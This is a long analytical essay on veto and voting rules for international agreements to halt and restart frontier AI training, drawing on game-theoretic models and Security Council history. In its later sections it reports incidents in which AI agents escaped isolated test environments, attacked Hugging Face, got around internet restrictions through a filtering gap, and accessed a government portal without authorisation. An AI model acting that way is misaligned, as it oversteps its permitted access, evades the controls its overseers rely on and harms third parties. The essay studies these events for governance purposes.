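The argument depends on who counts as a major stakeholder. If people deserve a veto over a technology because it might kill them, Brazil and Nigeria have as good a claim as the United States. If only countries with advanced chips or large armies receive one, the reason is their ability to wreck the agreement, as it was for the Security Council in 1945. The rule would also require everyone's consent to develop AI but no one's to continue a halt, even though a halt can harm people who never agreed to it, such as patients waiting for a drug that a more capable system might have helped discover.

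Aarne and Petrie also defend a veto over new restrictions, which would let permitted training continue. Without it, a majority could slow a type of chip or AI model used mainly by one country, or force a leading developer to share its technology. A larger and more varied group of approvers would make such abuse harder but take longer to agree on necessary changes.

### What a veto does to an agreement's stability

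A simple model by Aarne and Petrie illustrates how the fear of abuse could affect membership. Two powers have agreed to limit AI, and each gives the agreement a value of 1. Either can break it and start a race. Winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing it is worth 0. The race also has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, which is worth 0 to both. If *p* is the chance that the first to break the agreement wins when there is no catastrophe, then breaking it is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × *p* on average. This is less than 1 as long as *p* is below about 74%, so both powers have reason to stay.

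The model does not include a veto, but adding one is easy. Suppose one power has no veto and expects the others to write rules against it, so it values the agreement at only 0.8. It would then gain by breaking the agreement if *p* were above about 59%. A veto that removed this fear would raise the threshold back to 74%.

Other countries' vetoes could also make the agreement less valuable to a major power. It might value the agreement at 0.8 because it expected a rival to block useful research or demand concessions. A veto therefore makes the agreement more stable only if the members fear being outvoted more than they fear being blocked. The Soviet Union had good reason to fear being outvoted in 1946. A country with a large lead in AI might worry more that a rival would refuse to let it continue.

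### Hostage-taking and cheating

The greatest danger is that an approver could secretly free its own chips from the rules and then refuse to sign any updates or extensions. If the system needed its signature, this veto would lock down everyone else's chips while its own kept working, giving it a monopoly on advanced AI.

Letting fewer approvers extend the old rules would remove this power but allow another kind of cheating. If one signature were enough, a government could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. Chips could send other countries proof of which rules they were running, but the government could claim that any missing chips had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest storing each approver's signing key in a device that would not sign two conflicting sets of rules. They say the details need more research.

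They also recommend that governments limit the agreement to genuine threats to international security and write safeguards against abuse into national law. These safeguards would do little to restrain a veto holder that judged for itself whether its reasons qualified, because it could call almost any rival's progress a threat.

### Vetoes with stated grounds

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes that universities, funders and similar institutions, rather than states, hold a veto over military and other abusive uses of AI research. It calls the veto a "governance primitive", a basic building block without which other safeguards would have no force. The veto would cover the transfer and use of research, but not the research itself or its publication.

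A committee could use the veto only on grounds set in advance, such as a credible prospect of military use, surveillance of marginalised groups or a breach of international law. Its decisions could be appealed, and people who refused to cooperate with a harmful project would be protected from retaliation. Communities exposed to surveillance or attack would have binding votes on the committee. In the Security Council, by contrast, a permanent member can veto action over its own conduct without giving a reason.

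Sahoo and colleagues support their proposal with a mathematical model of how responsibility gets lost as work passes from one organisation to another. If *n* organisations are involved and α is the chance that each additional one coordinates with the rest, the enforceable share of responsibility is αⁿ⁻¹/*n*. With six organisations and an α of 0.95, this is about 13%. They assume that a veto raises it to 100%. The model does not test whether a committee would use its veto, or resist a government that wanted the technology.

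The historical examples that Sahoo and colleagues use vary in strength. Medical ethics boards can stop a study before it begins, which is close to what the proposal needs. The paper also treats the IAEA's inspections as a form of veto. But the agency could not make Iran stop enriching uranium, and enforcing its findings can require a Security Council decision that a permanent member may block.

An agreement between states could borrow fixed grounds and appeals. A country that wanted to stop a training run would have to name a specific danger, and its objection would lapse if an appeal body found no evidence for it. This would make it harder for a country to block a run to win unrelated concessions, such as on trade. The major powers would probably resist, because a country whose objection can be overruled no longer has a veto. They would ask who appointed the appeal body, much as the Soviet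 Union asked who would control the atomic authority that Baruch proposed.

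## Voting rules for stopping and restarting AI

A veto player is any person or body that must agree before a policy can change. The political scientist George Tsebelis showed in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) that adding a veto player can never make a policy easier to change. He uses the term "winset" for the set of alternatives that every veto player prefers to the existing policy. If the winset is empty, the policy cannot change. A new veto player may remove alternatives from the winset by rejecting them, but it cannot add any that an existing veto player rejects, so the winset shrinks or stays the same.

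Tsebelis mostly uses the term "status quo" but adds that "default solution" would be better, because a failure to agree does not always leave the existing policy in place. His theory is neutral between stopping and continuing. Someone who thinks frontier training is dangerous would want few veto players while it is running and many once it has stopped.

Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, gives the European Union as an example. Until 1987 its ministers in practice decided by unanimity. The Single European Act then let them decide by qualified majority, a threshold above half, and within five years they had adopted hundreds of laws and completed the single market. The governments had already agreed that they wanted a single market, so the new voting rule was probably not the only cause.

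According to *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs*, this theory usually predicts that countries with more veto players can commit to a policy more firmly but adapt it less easily. An AI agreement needs both commitment and adaptability, because each power has to trust that a halt will last, but evidence about the danger could change within weeks.

### The most tolerant and the most cautious power

Suppose five powers agree on the chance that continued training will cause a catastrophe, but differ in how much risk they accept. A accepts 1%, B 2%, C 5%, D 10% and E 20%.

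| Rule | Training stops when the risk exceeds | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| All five must agree to halt | 20% | E, the most risk-tolerant |
| Three of five can halt | 5% | C, in the middle |
| All five must agree to continue | 1% | A, the most cautious |

Now suppose halting and restarting both require all five to agree. The risk rises to 25%, and everyone agrees to stop. Safety research then brings it down to 8%. D and E want to restart, but A, B and C refuse, so the halt continues. If the risk had instead risen slowly to 8% during training, A, B and C would have asked for a halt, D and E would have refused, and training would have continued.

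The powers have the same views and face the same risk in both cases, so only the default differs. At any risk between 1% and 20%, training continues if it is already running and stays off if it has already stopped.

A sixth power that accepted a 3% risk would not change the outcome under either unanimity rule, because A and E would still have the most extreme risk limits. Tsebelis calls such a veto player "absorbed". Giving Britain a veto in an agreement between the United States and China might make no difference if its position always lay between theirs. A sixth power that accepted a 30% risk would make a unanimous halt harder to reach. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie expect a larger group of approvers to tolerate more risk.

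### Five powers vote on a halt

In reality the powers would also disagree about the size of the risk, and some would be wrong. Suppose each of the five supports a needed halt with probability 0.8 and an unneeded one with probability 0.1. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much the voting rule matters.

If *n* powers vote independently and each supports the halt with probability *p*, the chance of at least *k* votes in favour is

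P = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *i* = *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* powers out of *n*. For unanimity the formula reduces to *p*ⁿ, which here is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If any one power can call a halt, it becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For three of five, one adds the chances of exactly three, four and five votes: 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 = 0.942.

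| Votes needed to halt | A needed halt passes | An unneeded halt passes |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 99.97% | 41% |
| Two of five | 99.3% | 8.1% |
| Three of five | 94% | 0.9% |
| Four of five | 74% | 0.05% |
| Five of five | 33% | 0.001% |

The best rule depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose needed and unneeded halts come to a vote equally often. Letting one power halt training is better than requiring two only if missing a needed halt is more than 51 times as harmful as making an unneeded one. That could well be true if the danger is human extinction. Requiring two votes is better than requiring three if a missed halt is more than 1.4 times as harmful as an unneeded one. If unneeded halts came to a vote ten times as often as needed ones, both thresholds would be ten times as high.

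By this measure, requiring all five votes for a halt is better than requiring four only if an unneeded halt is more than 910 times as harmful as a missed one. The argument for unanimity therefore has to be that it gets the powers to join, as it was for the Security Council in 1945, rather than that it leads to good decisions.

With only two powers, the voting rule must either require both to agree to a halt or let either one order it alone. If both must agree, a needed halt passes 64% of the time and an unneeded one 1% of the time. If either can act alone, those rates rise to 96% and 19%.

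### Blocs and strategic votes

These results assume that each power decides independently, but allies often vote together. If A, B and C always vote as a bloc, they can pass a three-of-five halt by themselves, and the other two powers cannot pass one without them. The bloc's single judgement then decides every vote, which lowers the chance that a needed halt passes from 94% to 80% and raises the chance that an unneeded one passes from 0.9% to 10%. Under unanimity, the same bloc raises the chance that a needed halt passes from 33% to 51%, because only three separate judgements have to agree instead of five.

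Powers that do not coordinate can still make the same mistake. If all five rely on the same safety tests, and those tests miss one danger in ten, even a rule that lets any one power call a halt will stop only about 90% of dangers.

Blocs also affect how many votes a state needs to protect itself. If a change needs *k* of *n* votes, opponents can block it with *n* − *k* + 1 votes. With ten votes and a threshold of seven, four votes can block a change. Aarne and Petrie give the number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few. They expect major states to demand enough votes to block changes alone, which would make each of them an approver in practice. A state might accept fewer votes if it could not tell whether it would usually be in the majority or outvoted.

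Governments may also vote for reasons other than safety. A country that is behind in AI might support an unneeded halt so that it can catch up, while the leading country might demand something in return for supporting a necessary one. A government could also vote for a popular halt that it privately opposed if it expected another power to block the measure. These incentives depend on the voting rule, so the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 would change if the powers required a different number of votes.

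Even a power that cared only about safety might vote against its own judgement. Suppose a halt needs all five votes, and E's evidence suggests that it is unnecessary. E's vote matters only if the other four support the halt. With the probabilities used here, a four-to-one split in the evidence in favour of a halt is 910 times as likely when a halt is needed as when it is not. E should therefore trust the others and vote yes. But if all five reason this way, their votes no longer reflect their own evidence, and unneeded halts will pass much more often than the formula predicts.

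### Waiting for a restart

Suppose the five powers vote each month on whether to restart, and it is now safe to do so. If each power independently supports a restart with probability *p* = 0.8, all *n* = 5 agree 33% of the time. The expected number of votes needed is 1/*p*ⁿ, or about three. If one power always refuses, the restart never happens.

A slightly lower threshold removes this problem but raises the chance of restarting too early. While a restart remains unsafe, the powers have another chance each month to approve one by mistake. The last column below assumes that a restart remains unsafe for five years and that each power wrongly supports it with probability 0.1 at each of the 60 monthly votes.

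| Votes needed to restart | Expected number of votes | If one power always refuses | Chance of an unsafe restart within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 1.1 | 1.2 | 40% |
| Four of five | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3% |
| Five of five | 3.1 | Endless | 0.06% |

Requiring four of five votes looks like a good compromise on these numbers. A single power that always refuses can lengthen the expected wait by about one vote but cannot block a restart forever, and an unsafe restart remains unlikely. Voting less often would also reduce the risk of an unsafe restart, but it would lengthen the wait when training is safe.

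The calculation overestimates the chance of a unanimous restart because it assumes that each month's vote is independent of earlier ones. A government that refused in March will probably refuse again in April for the same reasons. In the extreme case, each power makes up its mind before the first vote and never changes it. The first vote then has a 33% chance of producing a unanimous restart, and if it fails, every later vote fails too.

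The powers could end up needing unanimous consent to restart AI without having chosen that rule. Finke cites Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets the parties end a treaty at any time if all of them consent. If a treaty imposed a halt and had no terms for ending it, each party could therefore veto ending it by agreement. Under Article 56, a party generally could not withdraw from such a treaty either, unless the parties had meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implied a right to it.

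The power that writes the restart proposal has an advantage too. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, uses the term "agenda setter" for a veto player that makes the others a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If all five powers would accept any training limit between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP rather than a continued halt, the agenda setter can choose the limit it likes best in that range. This advantage shrinks as the range narrows and disappears if one power rejects every restart.

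### Who gains from a deadlock

The Security Council has used close equivalents of four of the six main rules for an AI agreement:

| Rule | Result of a deadlock | Who has leverage | Matching Council case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous halt | Training continues | The power most willing to take risks | Vetoes on Syria, Ukraine and Gaza |
| Single-power halt | Training stops | Any power that wants a halt | The Iran snapback |
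| Unanimous restart | The halt continues | Any power that wants to stay stopped | The embargo on Iraq |
| Automatic expiry of a halt | Training resumes | Any power that can block renewal | The sanctions on Mali |
| Majority extension of current rules | The rules lapse without a majority | The majority, or a minority large enough to block it | No close match; procedural votes come nearest |
| Restricted fallback | Only limited computing continues | The power that can best manage under the limits | Loosely, North Korea, where sanctions outlasted the expert panel |

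Automatic expiry has the opposite effect if it applies to permission to train instead of to the halt, because a power that wants to stop can then refuse to renew the permission. The Council has no close equivalent to extension by majority vote, since any permanent member can veto the renewal of a substantive measure.

A restricted fallback makes refusal less dangerous for everyone, but not equally. A country with many profitable AI services might be content to keep running them for years, while a country still trying to catch up would be more anxious to resume research.

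An agreement can have different rules for stopping and restarting AI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends this for a single national project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Any staff member worried about an imminent and extreme risk could trigger a first halt through a designated contact. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. To resume training, the technical team would have to present a civilian-led board with a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risks were tolerable. The board would decide minor, reversible questions by simple majority and potentially irreversible ones by a larger majority.

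States could copy the sequence by letting any two of the five powers stop training for thirty days and any three extend the halt, then requiring four to approve a restart. With the earlier probabilities, a needed halt would start 99.3% of the time and an unneeded one 8.1% of the time. If no power changed its mind during the thirty days, only about one in ten of those unneeded halts would get the third vote needed to extend them.

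The comparison with a single project is limited, because an employee who stops work on a project does not usually gain from holding back a rival. But two governments could repeatedly trigger thirty-day halts for commercial reasons, so the powers would need a waiting period before the same pair could act again on the same evidence.

### When the powers would keep the agreement

None of these rules helps if a power expects to gain by secretly breaking the agreement. In Aarne and Petrie's two-power model, neither has reason to do so if:

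U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

U(W) is the value of winning the race, P(doom) is the chance of catastrophe, and P(W|D) is the chance that the first to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. Cooperation is worth 1, and defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0. If U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1, breaking the agreement has a higher expected value than cooperating when P(W|D) is above about 0.74.

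That threshold depends heavily on how much winning is worth. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the threshold drops to 0.56. A 33% chance of catastrophe would raise it back to about 0.75.

Even a power that was sure to win if catastrophe was avoided would keep the agreement if catastrophe was likely enough. Setting P(W|D) to 1 in the condition shows that P(doom) would have to exceed 1 − 1/U(W), which is 33% when U(W) is 1.5. Aarne and Petrie print the threshold as 1/U(W), which would give 67%. The two formulas agree only when U(W) is 2. When U(W) is larger, the printed threshold is too low and makes agreements look more stable than they are. At a U(W) of 4, it is 25% instead of the correct 75%.

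A country that is far ahead may not want to join. With an 80% chance of winning, a prize of 1.5 and a 10% risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 1.08, slightly more than cooperation. The leader would join if it thought the risk was above about 17%, or if its rival offered concessions that made cooperation worth more than 1.08.

The restart rule can affect P(W|D), because a power that had secretly freed its own chips could veto a restart to keep its rival's chips locked. If the veto raised its chance of winning from 60% to 80%, the agreement in the example would no longer be stable. Under an agreement that relied only on inspections, the rival could respond at once, which would keep P(W|D) closer to 50%. But both countries would then have many unrestricted chips ready for a sudden race, so P(doom) might be higher.

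Counting defeat and catastrophe as equally bad is unrealistic, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, because governments would probably rather lose to a human rival than to an AI system. If losing to a human rival is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold in their example falls from 0.74 to about 0.68. If catastrophe is also worth −2, it rises to about 0.86.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also let catastrophe be worse than defeat. In their model, two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. There are four possible situations:

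- Both states pause because the possible catastrophe outweighs anything they could win.
- Both race because each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Both prefer a joint pause to a race, but neither wants to pause alone.
- The leader prefers to pause, while the country behind it races to overtake.

A halt that requires both states to agree would be most useful in the third situation, because neither would have to pause alone. It would fail in the fourth, because the state that is behind would refuse. Roussel and colleagues find that a pause is easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage or when states are less certain that superintelligence is possible.

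An agreement that is stable at first may become unstable over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which countries stop developing more capable AI but keep adding computing power. As they add more, a country that cheats can catch up faster, which leaves its rival less time to respond. Deterring cheating then takes more monitoring, and eventually the burden of monitoring outweighs the benefits of cooperation.

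In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind and would need twelve months to catch a paused leader. After two years of growth in computing power, the follower would need less than six months. Cooperation can last for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries also commit to extra safety research that the other can verify, cooperation can last for 25.5 months.

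These dates come from an illustrative scenario with assumed national payoffs, so they are not forecasts. Even when cooperation is possible in the model, racing by both countries is also a stable outcome. Still, if restarting requires unanimity, a country that keeps refusing to lift the halt may eventually face a rival that would rather cheat than wait. Limiting new chips as well as training should delay that point, because the computing power available to a cheater would grow more slowly.

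## Where the Security Council comparison holds and fails for AI

The Security Council itself is unlikely to control AI. In December 2025 four of its members issued a statement on AI that took no position on governance. According to the Stimson Center, a US think tank, the wording reflected governments' disagreement over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI. How well the Council's record applies to a separate AI body run by rival powers depends on whom the members judge, who carries out their decisions, how fast they must act, what evidence they have and what they stand to lose.

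### Judging the veto holders themselves

The Council mostly makes decisions about countries without a veto, such as Iraq, Libya and Mali, whereas a joint US-Chinese body for AI would mostly make decisions about American and Chinese companies. The closest precedents are therefore the draft resolutions on permanent members' own conduct, such as those on Suez, Panama and Ukraine, which the members concerned vetoed.

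Arms control gives more reason for hope. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and had let each other's inspectors verify the destruction. Each accepted the limits because the other had to obey them too.

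But the two countries agreed on those limits before either was accused of breaking them. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, the treaty's commission for such disputes failed to settle the matter, and the United States withdrew in 2019. An AI agreement could follow the same course. The two governments might agree in advance on a limit for all training, as they did for missiles, but a vote to stop one country's company after an incident would be much more like the votes on Ukraine.

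A government might still give up a company's training run more easily than a war. The United States changed its position on a Gaza ceasefire within months, when an ally had to make most of the concession. But President Trump treats the AI companies' lead as a national one. He said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes" because it was "leading China by a lot" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

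### Carrying out the decision

The Security Council depends on governments to carry out its resolutions, and they supplied few of the troops for Rwanda in time. If AI chips needed regular signatures from several states to keep running, one state could stop training on its own by withholding its signature.

Nobody has built such chips for this purpose, and rivals would have reason to distrust them. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. One remedy they suggest is giving each chip two security processors, one from each bloc, and having the chip lock if their outputs differ.

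Inspectors would also have to check the factories. If they examined one chip in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 tampered chips and an over 99% chance of catching a batch of 5,000. Sampling would work fairly well against a secret training run, which needs many chips. It would do little against the theft of a finished model, which Aarne and Petrie think might take only one compromised chip.

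Automatic controls can also fail. On 20 September 2026 an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, got around internet restrictions during a training run at OpenAI. The run was supposed to stop automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI controlled the whole system and needed no other party's consent to stop the run.

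If the chips did work, a veto over them could be more powerful than a Council veto. Governments have sometimes escaped a reverse veto by ignoring the measure it protected, as African governments did with the flight ban on Libya, but a country with locked chips would have to break the locks or obtain other chips to resume training.

### How fast a halt has to be

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. In the first case, agents taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the second, on 20 September, an agent sent questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in domain name filtering.

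| | Hugging Face attack | Chatbot incident |
|---|---|---|
| First unauthorised internet access | 26 May | 20 September |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Began by 11 July | None |
| Alert that led to a stop | 19 July | About 15 minutes after the access |
| First stop | 19 July, when OpenAI began ending the tests | Nearly three hours after the access |
| Wider pause | Two weeks for some frontier training, longer for larger runs | All training of the most capable models, announced on 25 September |
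| Restart | 28 August for the large run | 1 October |
| Public announcement of the restart | 1 September | 23 October |

The summer dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards for the company's next model. For September, the time of the alert comes from Mediafax's Romanian news report *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, and the date of the restart comes from The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

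In the summer, OpenAI took far longer to understand the problem than to react to it. The alert came 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access. One internal team had noticed such access in late May, but the managers who handled an outage in early July did not grasp its significance. They rebuilt the affected software, and the agents were back online by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

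OpenAI then tightened its procedures. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule that, for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The stop on 20 September took about two hours longer than that, although it is unclear whether the alert had a high enough priority to trigger the rule.

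The Council can also act quickly when its members agree. It demanded Iraq's withdrawal from Kuwait on the day of the invasion in August 1990 and imposed an embargo four days later. It takes longer when they disagree. Members negotiated a draft resolution on the Strait of Hormuz for 17 days before Russia and China vetoed it, and they took 18 days to approve a larger force for Rwanda. OpenAI's pauses are not evidence of how long rival governments would need to agree on a halt, because the company did not have to persuade a rival.

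Rival companies might find a pause easier in one respect if all of them had to stop, since a company that stops alone can lose ground to its competitors. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control, but weakened that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Governments would still have to agree on what the halt covered. In July and August, OpenAI let some work resume under stricter controls while it held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI could decide case by case which work to allow, but two governments would have to negotiate each exception, and each might favour exceptions for the work in which its own companies were strongest.

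OpenAI also decided for itself when to restart training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* repeats the company's figure of 11 days, which counts from the incident. The restart came only six days after the wider pause was announced. Three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. A rival government would probably have wanted the fixes verified before agreeing to a restart.

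A vote between governments is badly suited to the first hours of an emergency. Someone on site has to be able to stop a run alone, and the governments can then vote on whether to extend the halt. A restart is less urgent, so they would have more time to examine the evidence.

### Agreeing on what happened

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack that day, but did not realise until 20 July that its own agents had carried it out, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face learned this about ten days after the intrusion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

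According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR later found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, not the one or two that earlier accounts had suggested. A government that voted on a halt in July would have relied on a badly mistaken account, even if OpenAI had told it everything the company knew.

Governments may also hear about incidents late. On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for medical services. Mediafax reported that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Australia is an American ally, and a rival of the United States could hardly expect to be told sooner.

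Evidence about AI can still be much better than evidence from a war. UN investigators never reached Khan Shaykhun in Syria, whereas OpenAI had detailed logs of its agents' actions and could quote their written reasoning. With full access to such logs, American and Chinese experts might well agree on what a model had done.

The accused company would hold the logs, however, and its government would have good reasons not to share them. OpenAI's agents had used previously unknown software flaws, so the logs described ways to break into computer systems. The logs could also reveal how the company trains its models. A Chinese inspector who saw everything might learn how to repeat the attack, while one who saw an edited version could object that the important parts were missing. Outside experts might help, but both governments would have to trust them. Russia rejected the findings on Syria even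 though the investigators worked for an international organisation.

Public statements about the planned U.S.-China warning channel do not specify even who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Agreement on the facts would not settle how serious the danger was. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", while Trump thinks fears about AI are overblown, according to Condon. Finke expects a similar difficulty if states appoint an expert council to decide when a halt can end. One government might worry most about mass unemployment and another about AI systems that humans can't control, so either could accept the council's findings and still reject its conclusion.

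### A shared danger and an unequal halt

In Syria, Russia and the United States backed opposing sides, so a resolution that helped one usually hurt the other. But an AI system that escaped human control could harm both the United States and China, and their leaders seem to accept this in general terms. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump in November 2026 that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

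A halt would still affect the two countries differently. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. OpenAI's largest run resumed 40 days after the July alert. If all American companies had stopped completely for 40 days while Chinese companies kept their usual pace, the United States would have lost a little under a fifth of its lead. A simultaneous halt would avoid that loss, but the country behind could still use the time to build data centres or improve its chips.

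American export controls complicate the bargain. The United States intends to keep restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, although it has allowed some under licence, according to VOA. A limit on computation would be a smaller sacrifice for a country that lacked the chips to exceed it. China might therefore accept a limit that American companies found very expensive. Alternatively, it might demand access to chips in return for agreeing to a halt that would also prevent it from catching up.

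The effect of a halt also depends on what it bans. According to Tom's Hardware, Hugging Face ended the attack with help from a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A ban on using advanced models would have deprived Hugging Face of that tool, but a ban on new training runs would not have.

Nuclear history suggests that a shared danger can bring rivals together, but only if their leaders take it seriously enough. Finke notes that President John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher. In Finke's view, strong beliefs about that danger led states to accept international nuclear inspections they might otherwise have found too burdensome or intrusive. In 1946, by contrast, both the American and Soviet governments knew what an atomic bomb could do, but neither was willing to become vulnerable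 first.

The American position in 2026 looks more like that of 1946. Trump calls AI "almost completely good", according to VOA. A serious incident could change his view or his successor's, as the missile crisis changed Kennedy's approach to Moscow. On present evidence, the common danger gives the two governments a reason to talk, but not enough reason for either to accept the other's veto over its companies.

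### Bias in the veto record

The comparison could be too pessimistic because vetoes attract attention, while routine agreement rarely does. Of all the proposals that the Council adopted or a veto blocked by the end of January 2026, 91% were adopted. The last resolution of 1989 was number 646, which allows a rough comparison by period:

| Period | Resolutions adopted | Proposals vetoed | Share adopted |
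|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–1989 | 646 | 193 | 77% |
| 1990–January 2026 | 2,169 | 71 | 97% |

These percentages leave out hidden vetoes and drafts that failed for lack of votes, which makes agreement look more common than it was. Sponsors also sometimes force a vote they know they will lose, to embarrass the member that casts the veto, and this makes agreement look less common. The share of drafts adopted is therefore not the probability that rivals would agree to halt AI.

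Sanctions over nuclear weapons are a better test than the total, because the stakes were high and the permanent members had conflicting interests. Between 2006 and 2017 the Council unanimously imposed and repeatedly tightened sanctions on North Korea, although China was North Korea's main trading partner. In 2010 Russia and China also voted for sanctions on Iran. This cooperation ended as their relations with the West worsened, and in May 2022 they vetoed a resolution to tighten the North Korean sanctions further.

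In all these cases, though, the permanent members restricted others and kept their own nuclear weapons. The precedent better supports a US-Chinese agreement to keep dangerous AI away from third countries and terrorist groups than one to stop American and Chinese companies.

Rivals also cooperate outside the Council, sometimes without publishing a text, as Trump and Xi did on military AI. Counting vetoes misses such agreements, but outsiders can't easily check the unpublished ones.

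A joint body would exist only if the powers had already agreed to create it, so its members might start out more cooperative than today's Council. This could be another reason to expect less deadlock over AI, though the cooperation might not last. The Council also began with an agreement among the major powers, who signed the Charter in June 1945, and the Soviet Union cast the first veto less than eight months later.
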